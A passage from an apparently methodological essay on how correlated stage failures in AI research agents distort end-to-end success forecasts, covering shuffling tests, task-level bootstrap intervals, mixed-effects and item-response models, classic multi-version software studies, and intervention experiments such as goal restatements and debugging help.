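Measured by overlap and phi, a model from another company shared more failures with the first agent than a model from the same company did. This is the opposite of the predicted order, and the difference was statistically significant for overlap. The odds ratio gives the predicted order, but the difference could easily be chance. Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute the reversal to the higher failure rate of the same-company model, which is smaller. It failed alone on 757 tasks, and each of those lowers the overlap whether or not the two agents' failures are linked. The odds ratio therefore removes the evidence for a reversal, but it isn't good evidence for the predicted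 order. The result for two copies of the same model is much firmer, because that pair had the strongest dependence on every statistic.

Bhardwaj and colleagues disclose that they chose to lead with the odds ratio after seeing the reversal. They had registered Kendall's tau, which is twice the covariance for pass/fail data and also reverses. A tester can avoid this problem by naming the main statistic in advance and publishing the four counts, so readers can calculate the others.

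The odds ratio has its own weakness when a cell is empty. In a supplementary test with a Grok model as the first agent, both agents failed on 33 tasks, only the second failed on 80, and the first never failed alone, so the raw odds ratio is infinite. Bhardwaj and colleagues used a standard correction that adds 0.5 to every cell, which gives about 1,490. Adding 0.1 would have given about 7,400. They warn against comparing the size of this result with the odds ratio from the main experiment, where failures were far more common. Overlap was only 0.29, so the two statistics again conflicted.

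### Counting failed stages across the whole run

Failure counts for pairs of stages don't determine the end-to-end success rate, so the tester also needs to count how many stages fail in each run. Suppose that in the same 200 runs, design failed 60 times, implementation 80, execution 60 and conclusion 100. The stage pass rates are then 0.70, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.50. If the stages failed independently, we could multiply these rates and expect about 29 runs to pass all four stages.

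| Failed stages | Runs observed | Predicted from the overall stage rates | Average after shuffling within each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58 | 29 | 45 |
| 1 | 58 | 74 | 62 |
| 2 | 36 | 67 | 52 |
| 3 | 22 | 26 | 30 |
| 4 | 26 | 4 | 11 |

The agent had about twice as many clean runs as predicted and more than six times as many complete failures. Some of this clustering could come from hard tasks, on which every stage tends to fail. The last column removes their effect by shuffling:

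1. Take the five runs at one task and deal their implementation verdicts out among those runs at random. Do the same, separately, for execution and conclusion.
2. Repeat this for every task, then count the failed stages in each run.
3. Do the whole thing perhaps 10,000 times and compare the real counts with the shuffled ones.

Shuffling preserves the agent's pass rate for each stage of each task but breaks the link between verdicts from the same run. If the data include several models, the tester should also shuffle verdicts only within each model, because pooling strong and weak models itself creates a correlation between stages. Every run needs a verdict at every stage, so the tester must first decide how to handle stages that a run didn't reach.

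Here the shuffled data average 45 clean runs, and the agent had 58. If only 20 of the 10,000 shuffles produced 58 or more, the p-value would be about 0.002. That would be good evidence that something varies between runs at the same task, though the test can't identify what.

With one run per task, every shuffled dataset is identical to the real one. With two runs, a task is informative about a pair of stages only if each stage passed once and failed once. Shuffling is then equally likely to put the two failures in the same run or in different runs. If both stages fail independently 30% of the time on every task, about 18% of tasks are informative, or seven out of 40. If the failures coincided in all seven, the p-value would be 1/128, the lowest possible.

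Real agents often get the same result when they repeat a task, which leaves fewer informative tasks. On the longest tasks in APIFlow-Bench, the correlation between repeats was about 0.75. With that correlation and the same 30% failure rate, only about one task in 90 would have mixed results at both stages, assuming that mixed results at one stage don't make them more likely at the other. If a shuffle finds no link between the stages in such data, that is not evidence that they fail independently.

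Having few repeats also shrinks the apparent effect. When the tester shuffles m runs, a verdict lands back in its own run one time in m, so the shuffled data retain some of the dependence they are supposed to lack. For two stages, the average excess of observed over shuffled joint passes, as a share of runs, is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)\text{Cov}_{\text{within}}$$

where the covariance is the average covariance between runs at the same task. Two repeats show half of it and five show 80%. Multiplying the excess by m/(m − 1) corrects the estimate for a pair, though it doesn't make the test any more sensitive.

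A tester who wants to separate bad runs from hard tasks should run more repeats, preferably on tasks the agent passes only some of the time. This differs from the usual advice. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), a study of coding tests, recommends a pilot with two or three repeats, then using the rest of the test budget for more problems, which makes sense for estimating an average score.

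### The error of studying only failed runs

People who analyse failures naturally start by collecting the runs that failed. This can make independent stages look strongly linked, in the wrong direction. Take two independent stages that each fail 30% of the time:

| | Share of all runs | Share after removing fully successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 49% | 0 |
| Only the first fails | 21% | 41% |
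| Only the second fails | 21% | 41% |
| Both fail | 9% | 18% |

Phi is 0 in the first column and −0.70 in the second. Every remaining run failed somewhere, so a run that passed the first stage must have failed the second. For two independent stages with pass rates p₁ and p₂, removing the successes always gives

$$\phi = -\sqrt{p_1 p_2}$$

so the distortion is worst for the best agents. The odds ratio falls from 1 to 0. Overlap stays at 0.18, because it never counted the runs that were removed.

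The bias is weaker with more stages, because a run can pass any two of them and still fail at another. For four independent stages that each fail 30% of the time, phi between any two is −0.16 among failed runs. In the 200 invented runs, where design and implementation failures are linked, removing the 58 clean runs lowers phi between those two stages from 0.36 to 0.18.

*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports easily misread figures from failed runs. Two copies of a language model each got half the information about a puzzle and had to solve it by exchanging messages. The experiment covered 11 models and 32 kinds of puzzle. A judge model then marked whether the pair had done four things: made only claims that came from the information provided, asked each other for missing facts, combined both halves before deciding, and recomputed the answer before accepting it. In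 67% of failed runs, the pair had failed at two or more of these.

That figure would be higher if the stages failed independently, so it isn't evidence of clustering. The average failed run had 2.2 failed stages out of four. At that average, 76% of failed runs would have at least two failed stages if the stages failed independently and equally often, and unequal rates would raise the percentage further.

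| Failed stages | Failed runs observed | If independent, with equal failure rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.8% | 4% |
| 1 | 20.2% | 20% |
| 2 | 22.5% | 37% |
| 3 | 22.7% | 30% |
| 4 | 21.8% | 9% |

The evidence of clustering is at the two ends of the table. Pairs failed all four stages more than twice as often as independence allows, and failed none of them three times as often. (They could fail the puzzle and no stage because Sun and colleagues selected runs by the puzzle's outcome.)

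The overlaps for the six pairs of stages range from 0.37 to 0.67. If every stage had failed at the average rate, 55% of these runs, independent failures would give an overlap of 0.38. Two pairs are close to that, and both involve the failure to ask questions. The highest overlap is between failing to combine the information and failing to recompute the answer, which may partly follow from the definitions. As Sun and colleagues point out, an agent can't recheck a combined answer that nobody has produced.

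So the failed runs contain more extreme cases than independent stages would produce. The figures don't show that one weakness caused several failures in the same conversation, because they pool all the models and puzzles, and weak models on hard puzzles would produce the same pattern. They also can't be used to estimate the correlation across all runs. Selecting failed runs hides positive dependence if a single failed stage usually ruins the answer, as in the calculation above, but creates it if pairs usually recover from one failure but not from several. Judging errors add some uncertainty, since the judge's agreement with a majority of human experts ranged from a kappa of 0.51 for recomputing the answer to 0.73 for combining the information.

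Sun and colleagues ran each model 50 times on each kind of puzzle and had the judge mark the successful runs as well, which would be plenty of data for a shuffling test. But each run used a newly generated puzzle, so the test would not control for differences in difficulty between puzzles of the same kind.

### Confidence intervals from whole tasks

A tester who treats the 200 invented runs as independent can calculate an interval for the odds ratio from the four counts. The standard error of its logarithm is

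$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{100}+\frac{1}{40}+\frac{1}{20}+\frac{1}{40}} = 0.33$$

which gives a 95% interval from 2.6 to 9.6. This is too narrow, because the five runs at one task tend to agree and so contain less information than five runs at different tasks.

Resampling whole tasks, a form of the bootstrap, allows for this. The tester draws 40 tasks at random from the original 40, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The tester recalculates the odds ratio using all five runs of each drawn task, repeats the process perhaps 10,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes this kind of resampling. The same draws also give intervals for phi, overlap and the end-to-end rate. To compare two agents that attempted the same tasks, the tester calculates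 the difference between them in each draw, since their separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is clear.

*Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) used this method for the pass rates of agents that attempted 15 tasks five times each. The resulting intervals were typically about 1.5 times as wide as intervals that treated every attempt as independent. If the same factor applied to the invented runs, the interval for the odds ratio would extend from 1.9 to 13. It would still exclude 1, the value under independence, but the tester could no longer tell whether a bad design doubles the odds of bad code or multiplies them by ten.

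*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that the mistake is easy to miss because the estimate doesn't change. One of its datasets has 5,200 judged answers from only eight distinct units, each a prompt with its paraphrases.

Sometimes even a task is too small a unit to resample. In EXP-Bench, for example, tasks from one paper share its code and subject, so resampling whole papers would be safer. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) tested the effect of such grouping on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks drawn from a few software repositories. It found 13 models in the leading tier when it resampled tasks individually and four when it allowed for effects shared within a repository.

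## Separating the effects of model, task and run

Most published stage results come from running several models on the same set of tasks. A correlation between stages in such data can be due to differences between models, differences between tasks, or problems in particular runs. These explanations have different consequences for a forecast, and a single two-by-two table isn't enough to distinguish them.

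### Pooling strong and weak models

Suppose one model passes every stage 90% of the time and another passes every stage 50% of the time. Each model's stages are independent, and each model makes half of the runs. The pooled rate at every stage is 0.70, so the product for four stages is 0.24. The pooled end-to-end rate is

$$\frac{0.90^4 + 0.50^4}{2} = 0.36$$

Each model's failures are uncorrelated across stages, so multiplying its stage pass rates gives the correct probability of passing every stage, 0.66 for the strong model and 0.06 for the weak one. Multiplying fails only when runs from the two models are pooled, because a pass at one stage is then evidence that the run came from the stronger model.

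The same numbers appeared earlier for a single agent that checked its work carefully in half of its runs and not at all in the other half. The pooled results would be identical in both cases, with a phi of 0.19 between every pair of stages. Only the column recording which model made each run distinguishes them.

A standard identity separates the two sources. If the runs fall into groups, the covariance between two stages is the average covariance inside the groups plus the covariance of the groups' own stage rates:

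$$\text{Cov}(h_1,h_2) = E\left[\text{Cov}(h_1,h_2 \mid \text{group})\right] + \text{Cov}\left(E[h_1 \mid \text{group}],\ E[h_2 \mid \text{group}]\right)$$

With the two models as groups, the first term is zero. Each model's rates lie 0.20 from the average at both stages, so the second term is 0.20² = 0.04.

Tasks can be groups too. In the next table, half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and each stage of a run passes independently at the rate shown.

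| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Weak model | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.825 | 0.575 | 0.70 |

The covariance between any two stages is now 0.061. Differences between the models account for 0.040 of it and differences between the tasks for 0.016. The remaining 0.006 comes from combinations of model and task, since hard tasks reduce the weak model's performance more. The runs contribute nothing, yet the pooled end-to-end rate has risen to 0.40.

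The error from multiplying average stage rates depends on what the forecaster wants to predict. For the strong model alone, the product is 0.66, close to the true rate of 0.67. For the weak model, the product is 0.06 and the true rate is 0.12, because its results vary so much between easy and hard tasks. A forecaster who also knew whether the next task was easy or hard could multiply the table's stage rates for that model and difficulty and make no error.

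### Why independent programs fail on the same inputs

Software engineers worked out the effect of hard tasks in the 1980s. To make critical software safer, several teams would write the same program separately, and the system would run every version and take a majority vote. Engineers hoped the versions would fail independently, which would make simultaneous failures extremely rare. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that this hope is unrealistic even if the teams don't influence one another.

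Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen team's program fails on input x. On any one input, two separately written programs fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = \left(E[\theta]\right)^2 + \text{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term is the product of the two failure rates. The second is zero only if all inputs that occur are equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, and the two conditions are equally common. Each coin therefore lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails together with probability 0.26, instead of the 0.25 expected under independence.

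The difference is far larger for programs that rarely fail. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example with five possible inputs. One input makes up 99% of use, and every program handles it correctly. Each of the other four causes between 10% and 70% of programs to fail. A randomly chosen program then fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two such programs would fail together 0.003% of the time, but they fail together 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often.

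Knight and Leveson found the same kind of clustering in real programs in a 1986 experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They gave the students the same specification and told them not to discuss it with each other. They then ran all the programs on a million random test cases. Six programs never failed, and each of the others passed more than 99% of the tests. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if the programs had failed independently at the same rates. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

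Every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so the faults did not simply come from gaps in education shared by programmers at one university. In one such fault, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which goes wrong when the computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of the problem may be harder than others, and the students gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts they found difficult.

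To apply the formula to research, read "task" for "input" and "stage" for "program". Tasks that are hard at every stage produce more double failures than independence implies, and by the same covariance more double passes. But a task that is hard to design for may be easy to code. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to teams that use different methods and so find different inputs difficult. If θ_A and θ_B are the two failure probabilities,

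$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \text{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

This covariance can be negative, and the versions then fail together less often than independent ones would. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming this for a real safety system, but it seems less far-fetched for research stages. Suppose half of the tasks have a clear question but badly documented code, so an agent passes design 90% of the time and implementation 50% of the time. The other half have a vague question but clean code, and the rates are reversed. If the stages are independent within each task, the agent passes both in 45% of runs. Its overall pass rate is 70% for each stage, so independence across all runs would give 49%. A trade-off within runs, such as long debugging that leaves no time for the conclusion, can produce the same figures, but in this example the shortfall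 comes only from differences between tasks.

Littlewood and Miller also found a precise duality between the choice of input and the choice of program. Two programs run on one input of unknown difficulty follow the same algebra as one program of unknown quality run on two inputs. Pooling unequal models therefore distorts the product in the same way as pooling unequal tasks.

### Robot agents that fail at the same stage

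In *Embodied First Exam*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of shared difficulty in language-model agents that controlled simulated robots. They divided most of the tasks into stages. For example, a robot that has to store a tomato in a shut fridge must first open the door, then place the tomato on a shelf, and finally shut the door, which makes three stages. Each agent attempted each test once. When an attempt failed, another AI agent used the replay and logs to identify the stage where it went wrong. This was the stage of either an irreversible event, such as a fall, or the earliest uncorrected mistake.

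Wang and colleagues then measured how often two agents that failed the same test had failed at the same stage. If three agents fail a test, two at the first stage and one at the third, one of the three pairs matches. They focused on the three strongest agents, which ran GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, because weaker agents often failed before completing anything and would match for that reason alone. Of the tests where the agents had only the robot's sensors and normally couldn't start again, 217 had at least two failures to compare. On average, 56% of pairs failed at the same stage (95% interval 50% to 62%), compared with 31% expected by chance.

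The chance baseline places each agent's failure at random but keeps the tendency of failures to occur early or late in a task, as estimated from the same agents' failures on the other tasks. Agents therefore get no credit for agreeing only because most attempts end at the first stage. The baseline doesn't control for what a stage requires. Robots fail much more often at some kinds of stage, such as wiping a surface, than at others, so two agents could agree because each fails at the one difficult kind of stage in the task.

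Wang and colleagues checked this for all eight agents. Observed agreement was 61%, compared with 37% for the baseline that uses only the position of the stage. A baseline that uses how often each type of stage fails in other tasks gave 48%, or 51% with rates from the same group of related tasks. The type of stage accounts for roughly half of the agreement above the position baseline. The rest must come from something more particular to the task, or from tendencies that the agents share.

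The result is good evidence that tasks have their own difficult stages, but it doesn't show whether one agent's failures cluster within a run, because each pair consists of two different agents and each failed attempt has only one failure stage. Among pairs that failed at the same stage in these tests, only 40% had a type of failure in common. In one task, the robot had to catch a ball in a cup, pour it into a slot and catch it again as it came off a ramp. Seven of the eight agents made the first catch and missed the second. Four touched the slot or the ramp with the cup, which the rules forbid, one held the cup too high, and two never got the ball out of the cup.

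### A model with a term for each source

With a table of stage verdicts from several models, tasks and repeats, a tester can estimate all these effects at once. The usual tool is a mixed-effects logistic model. It predicts the log odds of a pass, meaning the logarithm of the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{pass})}{1-P(\text{pass})} = \beta_s + u_m + v_t + w_{mt} + r_{mtj}$$

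Here s is the stage, m the model, t the task and j the repeat. The software estimates a separate β for each stage. It treats the other four terms as random draws from normal distributions centred on zero and estimates how widely each varies.

| Term | What a large variance means | Data that identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Model, u | Some models do better than others at every stage | Many models on the same tasks |
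| Task, v | Some tasks are harder for every model | Many tasks, each attempted by several models |
| Model–task pair, w | Particular models do unusually well or badly on particular tasks | Repeats of the same model on the same task |
| Run, r | Some attempts go better than others by the same model at the same task | Several stages scored in the same run, with repeats |

The last column follows from which terms two verdicts share. A design verdict and an implementation verdict from the same run share all four terms. If they come from different repeats of the same model and task, they share all but the run term. If they come from the same model on different tasks, they share only the model term, and if they come from different models on the same task, they share only the task term. The tester can therefore learn about the run term by measuring how much more closely design and implementation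 verdicts agree within a run than across repeats.

Without repeated runs, we can estimate only the sum of the run and model–task variances. In the robot tests, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon between them solved 64 sensor-only tests that GPT-6 Astra failed. They may be better suited to those tasks, or GPT-6 Astra may have failed by chance. Wang and colleagues point out this ambiguity and plan to run each test several times. They do have a rough substitute, a second run of GPT-6 Astra in which the software no longer told the agent when it had succeeded. This run solved between 14% and 28% of the tests that the first run had failed, depending on the type of stage, so some of those failures were probably due to chance.

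Repeating runs is not enough to estimate the run effect if each run gives only a single pass or fail. Repeats show how consistently a model passes a task, but the run effect is what verdicts from the same run have in common, so estimating it requires more than one verdict per run.

The run term captures only misunderstandings that vary between attempts. If a model misreads a question in one attempt out of five, the misreading adds to the run variance. If it misreads the question every time, the effect adds to the model–task term, and if the task description misleads every model, it adds to the task term. The study of small firms' digital technology described earlier, where two models both missed the published study's target, could be an example of the last case. A tester who finds almost no run variance has shown that outcomes are repeatable, but the models may be repeating the same misunderstandings.

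The variances are easier to interpret when converted back to pass rates. Suppose a model passes each stage of a task with probability 0.70 in an average run, and the run term has a standard deviation of 1. The probability is then 0.46 in a run one standard deviation worse than average and 0.86 in a run one standard deviation better. Averaged over all runs, the stage pass rate is 0.67. Independence would therefore give a pass rate of 0.20 for all four stages, but the end-to-end rate is 0.29.

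That calculation assumes that run quality is normally distributed. A normal curve fits badly if an agent usually does well but occasionally ruins a whole run, because the distribution is then lopsided. As with the shared-cause and varying-quality models, two distributions can give the same results for every pair of stages but different end-to-end rates. The tester should simulate data from the fitted model and check that it reproduces the observed numbers of runs with zero, one, two, three and four failures.

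The equation also assumes that an easy task is easier at every stage by the same amount, which the robot results contradict. Adding a term for each combination of task and stage lets the equation represent a task that is hard at only one stage. Without these terms, a task that is hard only to code can appear fairly hard throughout. The equation may also need a term for each combination of model and stage, since a model may be good at design and poor at coding.

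"Model" usually means a model together with its harness. On the 456 sensor-only tests in the core set, GPT-6 Astra solved 34% in OpenAI's Codex and 22% in Anthropic's Claude Code. Unless some runs swap harnesses, the model term includes the effects of both the model and the harness.

### Several abilities

A single number for each model implies that the best model at design is also the best at everything else. Item response theory, the branch of statistics that test makers use to relate answers to abilities, offers a way to relax this. It treats abilities as latent, meaning that nobody observes them directly and they have to be inferred from the pattern of passes and failures. For two abilities, the term u in the equation becomes

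$$\lambda_{s1}\,\theta_{m1} + \lambda_{s2}\,\theta_{m2}$$

where θ_m1 and θ_m2 are the model's abilities. The loadings λ describe how strongly each stage depends on each ability. Here is an invented set of loadings for goal understanding and debugging:

| Stage | Goal understanding | Debugging |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Implementation | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Execution | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Conclusion | 0.9 | 0.3 |

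If the two abilities vary independently between models, each with a variance of 1, models that do well at one stage will tend to do well at other stages that need the same ability. The covariance between the log odds of success at design and at conclusion is 1.0 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93. Between design and execution it is 1.0 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.20. A tester who finds this pattern across models has some reason to prefer an explanation with two abilities to an explanation with one.

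Because this model adds the abilities together, strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. The psychologist Susan Embretson's multicomponent model has no such compensation. It gives each component of a task its own probability of success, and a person succeeds at the task only by succeeding at every component:

$$P(\text{pass}) = \prod_k \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_k - b_k)}}$$

where b_k is the difficulty of component k. Take an agent whose understanding exceeds the task's demands by 3 units and whose debugging falls short of them by 1. Adding the two with equal weights gives log odds of 2, or an 88% chance of passing. In Embretson's model, the agent gets through the understanding component 95% of the time and the debugging component 27% of the time, so it passes 26% of the time.

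Embretson's version seems closer to the truth for a whole research task, where every stage has to be right. Even excellent debugging doesn't rescue an experiment that answers the wrong question. Within a stage, strength in one skill may partly compensate for weakness in another. For instance, a model that is good at debugging may investigate strange numbers and discover that it measured the wrong thing.

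Embretson's formula multiplies the probabilities of success on each component, but those probabilities are for one test-taker with fixed abilities on one task. If models that are better at one component tend to be better at the others, the group's average success rate is higher than the product of its average component rates, as in the example with rates of 0.90 and 0.50. Multiplying leaderboard averages therefore underestimates the group's average success rate, even if the formula holds for each model.

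### Checking for leftover correlation

Both kinds of statistical model assume local independence, meaning that once the abilities and difficulties are known, passing one stage gives no further information about passing another. This is weaker than the assumption behind the product rule, because it allows stages to be correlated across a whole leaderboard as long as differences between models and tasks fully explain the correlation.

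The most popular check is a statistic called Q3, which the psychometrician Wendy Yen introduced in 1984. The tester uses the fitted model to predict the chance of a pass for each verdict, then subtracts that prediction from the result (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) to get a residual. If the predicted chances are 0.80 for design and 0.70 for implementation, a run that passes design and fails implementation has residuals of +0.20 and −0.70. Q3 is the correlation between the two stages' residuals across runs.

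Q3 distinguishes the two cases in the pooling example. For the two models with rates of 0.90 and 0.50, the predictions differ by model and the residuals are uncorrelated, so Q3 is 0. For the single agent that is careful in half its runs, the best prediction without looking inside the run is always 0.70, so the residuals keep the whole correlation and Q3 is 0.19.

To detect correlation within runs, the tester has to leave the run term out of the predictions. The tester can then put it back to check whether one overall quality per run is enough to explain the correlation. If implementation and execution still have a clearly positive Q3 while the other pairs do not, something links those two stages in particular, such as faulty code that makes the program crash.

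*A Q3-Based Permutation Test for Assessing Local Independence* (2016) explains that Q3 has no known sampling distribution, so people generally judge whether it is too large by comparing it with an arbitrary cut-off such as 0.2. A fixed cut-off is especially risky for research stages because there are so few of them. Estimating each run's quality from its own verdicts absorbs part of their variation, which makes the residuals negatively correlated. For n independent items, the average Q3 is then roughly −1/(n − 1). This is about −0.02 for a school test with 50 questions but −0.33 for four stages, so a Q3 of zero across four stages could be a sign of dependence.

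The shuffling procedure from the previous section needs no cut-off. The tester refits the model and recalculates Q3 after each shuffle, then compares the original value with the values from the shuffled data. As before, this works only if repeats give mixed results, and item response theory can't compensate when they don't.

### Too few models, and factors without names

Psychologists who fit statistical models with several abilities often have thousands of test-takers, while a comparison of research agents may have only ten or twenty models. Adding tasks makes each model's score more precise, but the spread of abilities still has to be estimated from those few scores. Even if a tester could observe the abilities of ten models without error, an estimated standard deviation of 1.0 would have a 95% interval from 0.69 to 1.83.

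Separating the effects of goal understanding and debugging is harder still, because strong models tend to be better at both. If the correlation between the two abilities is 0.9, each predicts 81% of the variation in the other. Only the remaining 19% helps to separate their effects, so 15 models provide about as much information for this purpose as three models with unrelated abilities. The 15 models are also rarely independent, since several may be successive versions from one company, with similar training and faults.

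Unless the tester fixes some loadings in advance, many different sets of loadings fit the data equally well, so the fitted loadings can't show what the abilities are. For example, instead of one factor for understanding and one for debugging, the software could report one for a model's overall strength and another for how much better it understands than it debugs. Each new factor is a combination of the old ones, and the predicted pass rates are exactly the same. A convention in the software determines which pair it reports.

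Even when a factor is stable, its loadings don't show what it represents. If design and conclusion load heavily on it, it could represent goal understanding. It could also represent statistical knowledge, which both stages require, or writing ability, because a judge grades both stages mainly from what the agent has written, whereas a computer can check whether code runs.

To help determine whether the factor reflects understanding, the tester could have each agent restate the research question before it begins and ask people to grade the restatement. Comparing average grades across models would help little, because strong models will probably be better at both restating questions and debugging. Comparing repeated runs of one model on one task would be more useful. If the factor reflects understanding, runs that begin with a wrong restatement should fail at design and conclusion more often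 than runs that begin with a right one, even if the wrong restatement is equally well written.

Comparing repeated runs of the same model on the same task also guards against assuming that a correlation across models holds within a run. Models that understand goals well may debug well only because their developers spent more on training them. In that case, the correlation wouldn't show that a model debugs worse when it has misunderstood the goal.

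## Testing a suspected shared cause by changing it

A tester cannot tell from the number of runs in which two stages both fail whether one weakness damaged both stages or failure at one caused failure at the other. Either explanation fits the earlier table of 200 invented runs, in which the agent passed both design and implementation 100 times and failed both 40 times.

One agent misreads the goal in 16% of its runs and then fails both stages. In its other runs, the stages are independent, with pass rates of 83% for design and 71% for implementation. The other agent never misreads the goal, but its errors propagate. It passes design 70% of the time, and its code is correct 71% of the time after a sound design and 33% of the time after a bad one. Both agents produce the same table on average, however many runs the tester adds. They differ only when the tester changes something:

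| | Agent that misreads the goal | Agent whose errors propagate |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Design 70%, implementation 60% | Design 70%, implementation 60% |
| Tester corrects any misreading | Design 83%, implementation 71% | Design 70%, implementation 60% |
| Tester supplies a sound design | Implementation 60% | Implementation 71% |

The last row assumes that the agent can read a sound design and still misunderstand the goal. If the design clears up the misunderstanding, implementation improves for both agents.

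For a fair comparison, the tester should randomly assign runs to the changed and unchanged conditions, using the same model and tasks in both. Some debugging tools already make such changes automatically. *DoVer* (2025) picks a step that may have caused a failure, edits the agent's instructions or plan, reruns the task and compares the result with the original run. *CausalFlow* (2026) proposes replacements for individual steps and reruns the task where it can. For web-browsing tasks, it uses a language model to predict the outcome instead, which is weaker evidence. With either tool, the new run can succeed by chance rather than because of the change. If an agent passes a task 40% of the time, an unchanged rerun of a failed attempt will also succeed 40% of the time, so the tester needs unchanged reruns for comparison.

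### What should happen to the scores

In the earlier shared-cause model with c = 0.2 and q = 0.875, a misunderstanding ruins a fifth of the runs, and each stage passes 87.5% of the time in the rest. Suppose a clearer statement of the goal prevents half of the misunderstandings. Each stage's pass rate rises from 0.70 to 0.9 × 0.875 = 0.79, and the end-to-end rate rises from 0.47 to

$$0.9 \times 0.875^4 = 0.53$$

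A fix that helps only with coding can produce the same end-to-end gain. If it raises the implementation rate in the unruined runs from 0.875 to 0.984, the end-to-end rate is

$$0.8 \times 0.984 \times 0.875^3 = 0.53$$

| | Before | Half the misunderstandings prevented | Only implementation improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation rate | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Rate at each other stage | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
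| End-to-end rate | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Runs that fail every stage | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Phi between implementation and another stage | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| Phi between two other stages | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.58 |

A tester can tell the two fixes apart by the scores of the other stages, but not by implementation and end-to-end success alone. The coding fix also raises phi between implementation and the other stages, because misunderstandings account for nearly all the remaining implementation failures. An increase in correlation after a fix therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the fix created a new problem.

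The end-to-end rate is also the score that requires the most runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting the first fix at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need about 1,140 independent runs in each condition if comparing end-to-end rates, 390 if comparing the rates at one stage, and 200 if comparing how many runs fail every stage.

### Restating the goal

To test whether misunderstandings cause the correlation, the tester gives the agent a short restatement of the research question at the start of half of the runs. A person who knows the reference solution writes the restatement, and another person checks that it is correct and doesn't give away the method. In the other runs, the agent gets a text of the same length in the same place that contains no useful information.

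If misunderstandings are a shared cause, reducing them should improve design, implementation and conclusion. Execution should change little if the scorer checks only that the code finishes. The correlation among the three improved stages should fall, though hard tasks and other weaknesses will usually keep it above zero.

Better code could also result from better designs, which would be propagation. To check, the tester can run a second experiment that starts at implementation, giving every run the same sound design but only half of them the restatement. If the restatement still improves the code, misunderstandings harm coding directly. If it doesn't, the sound design may have already corrected the misunderstandings.

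A restatement can mislead the tester by revealing too much. In the label-smoothing experiment, naming the right accuracy measure would do part of the design work for the agent. Extra text can also cause errors. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, a small language model, process up to 400 records, keeping a running count, adding two numbers from each record and flagging duplicates. When Serval repeated the rules before every record, the model made a mistake with duplicates within the first 25 steps in all eight runs. It made none that early without the repetition. Irrelevant text made the running count wrong in all 20 runs; without it, the count was perfect. Stronger agents may be less fragile, but the tester should give the restatement only once and include a third group with no added text.

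### Helping with debugging

In this experiment, a helper watches half of the runs. Whenever the code crashes or does something the agent didn't intend, the helper explains the cause and gives the correction, but says nothing about the research plan.

Implementation and execution should improve, and so should conclusions that faulty output would have made worse. Design should improve only if coding trouble had led the agent to simplify the design and the scorer reads the final version. The correlation between implementation and execution should fall, but the correlation between design and conclusion should stay about the same.

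Debugging help also saves time and money, which can improve every later stage even if debugging was never the shared weakness. Giving both groups a generous budget reduces this problem. The helper may also correct a scientific mistake while fixing the code, so someone who hasn't seen the scores should check the help for such corrections.

How the helper records a correction also matters. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) froze agents at 319 points where they had entered a wrong value in a planning grid. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then continued from each point, and the researchers scored the next two or three grid entries that still needed a correct value.

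| Change to the agent's history | Entries correct at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Neutral note | 51% |
| Truthful note with the error and the correct value | 66% |
| False record that the agent had entered the correct value | 44% |

In all four conditions, the grid still contained the wrong value. The equivalent mistake in a research run would be to correct the code in the agent's history but leave the faulty file on disk. The helper should correct the file and tell the agent about the change.

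Most of the benefit from the truthful note, 11.6 of 15.2 percentage points, came from the entry named in the note. In a separate test, a note with only the correct value kept most of the full note's benefit, while a warning that identified the error without correcting it had no clear effect. Debugging help could similarly raise a score just by supplying answers, and the higher score would then be weak evidence about whether poor debugging had caused failures elsewhere.

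### Planting errors in a model's history

Mistakes could also cluster because an agent's earlier errors remain in its context. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this by planting errors. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. On every turn, the model received a word and had to add the word's number to a running total. They replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

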